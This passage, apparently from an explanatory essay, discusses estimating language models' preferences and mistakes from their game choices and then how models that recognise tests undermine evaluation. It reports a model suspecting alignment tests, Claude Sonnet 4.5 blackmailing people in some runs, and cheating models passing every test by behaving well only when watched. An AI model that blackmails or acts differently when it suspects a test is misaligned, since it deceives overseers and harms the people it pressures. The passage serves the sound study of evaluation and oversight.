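Inferring a model's preferences from its choices is also difficult, because a model can choose badly by mistake. Suppose that in each round a model can keep ten tokens or give them to a partner, whose gain varies from round to round, and that it gives them away in 20% of rounds. It might care only about its own tokens but choose at random in 40% of rounds, giving the tokens away half of those times. Or it might care about the partner and give whenever the partner would gain enough, which happens in 20%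 of rounds. The total is the same in both cases, but only deliberate gifts would be concentrated in the rounds where the partner gains most.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published a method in October that uses such patterns to estimate preferences and mistakes together. It assumes that a model values an outcome by this formula:

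U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* say how much money, inequality and the environment matter, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. (The full formula also divides the result by a constant.)

The method allows for a model that sometimes picks worse actions. A precision parameter, β, sets how much more likely the model is to choose a better action. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if β is 1, each extra point of value makes an action 2.7 times as likely. Other parameters allow for completely random choices, a habit of repeating the last action, and a failure to plan ahead. A computer tries many combinations of preferences and mistakes and favors those that make the observed choices most probable.

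The researchers applied this to three models playing three games. In one game, each player decides how many of ten tokens to put into a common fund. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives the partner 0.8. If only money matters and *a* is 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.1, so the player should contribute all ten. If *a* is 0, contributing a token is worth −0.6, so the player should keep all ten.

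In economists' standard tasks for measuring preferences, the models looked like the first kind of player, with *a* at about 0.5 for all three. In the games they looked like the second kind. There *a* was close to 0, and in most of the games the environment also mattered less. Poor planning doesn't explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences from the standard tasks predicted.

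The partner in the games was a script, and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed. A model may have treated the partner as part of a puzzle rather than as someone to be generous to. If so, the low value of *a* may not apply when the model deals with people.

In the part of the study where models had instructions about what to value, estimates from one game helped predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that a model would follow its instructions perfectly, which models often failed to do. When models had instructions to care only about the environment, the estimated weight *v*, which would be 1 under perfect obedience, averaged 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another.

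The method can't always separate preferences from mistakes. If a model contributes little in a game with several rounds, it may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may fail to account for the later benefits of cooperation. Abels and colleagues vary the games to separate such explanations, but they acknowledge that more than one combination of preferences and mistakes may fit the same choices. The formula also leaves out any motive that isn't about money, inequality or the environment.

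In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address another source of confusion, a model's beliefs about the facts. They ask the model both what it would do and how likely the unknown facts are. If it starts recommending treatment once it puts the probability of a disease at 20%, for example, it counts a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.8/0.2). Without the probabilities, one couldn't tell whether a model recommends treatment because it gives missed cases a lot of weight or because it overestimates the chance of disease.

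### When a model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 started to blackmail people in some runs when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, so a model's good behavior can depend on recognizing a test.

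The calculation about the 1,000 models can fail if some models suspect they are being tested. Suppose that half of the 100 cheaters recognize every test and behave well in it. After 20 clean runs, those 50 remain, along with about one of the other cheaters and the 900 honest models. The probability that a model with a clean record cheats is then 5.3%, not 0.1%. More runs of the same kind would barely lower it, because the 50 cheaters would pass those too.

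Asking the model instead doesn't avoid the problem, because "Would you ever invent a case?" is easier to recognize as a test than a request for a legal brief.

The law firm can get better evidence from the briefs the model writes for real clients. If the firm checks 100 of them at random and finds no invented cases, it can be fairly confident that the model invents cases in fewer than 3% of its briefs. A model that invented cases in 3% of its briefs would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).
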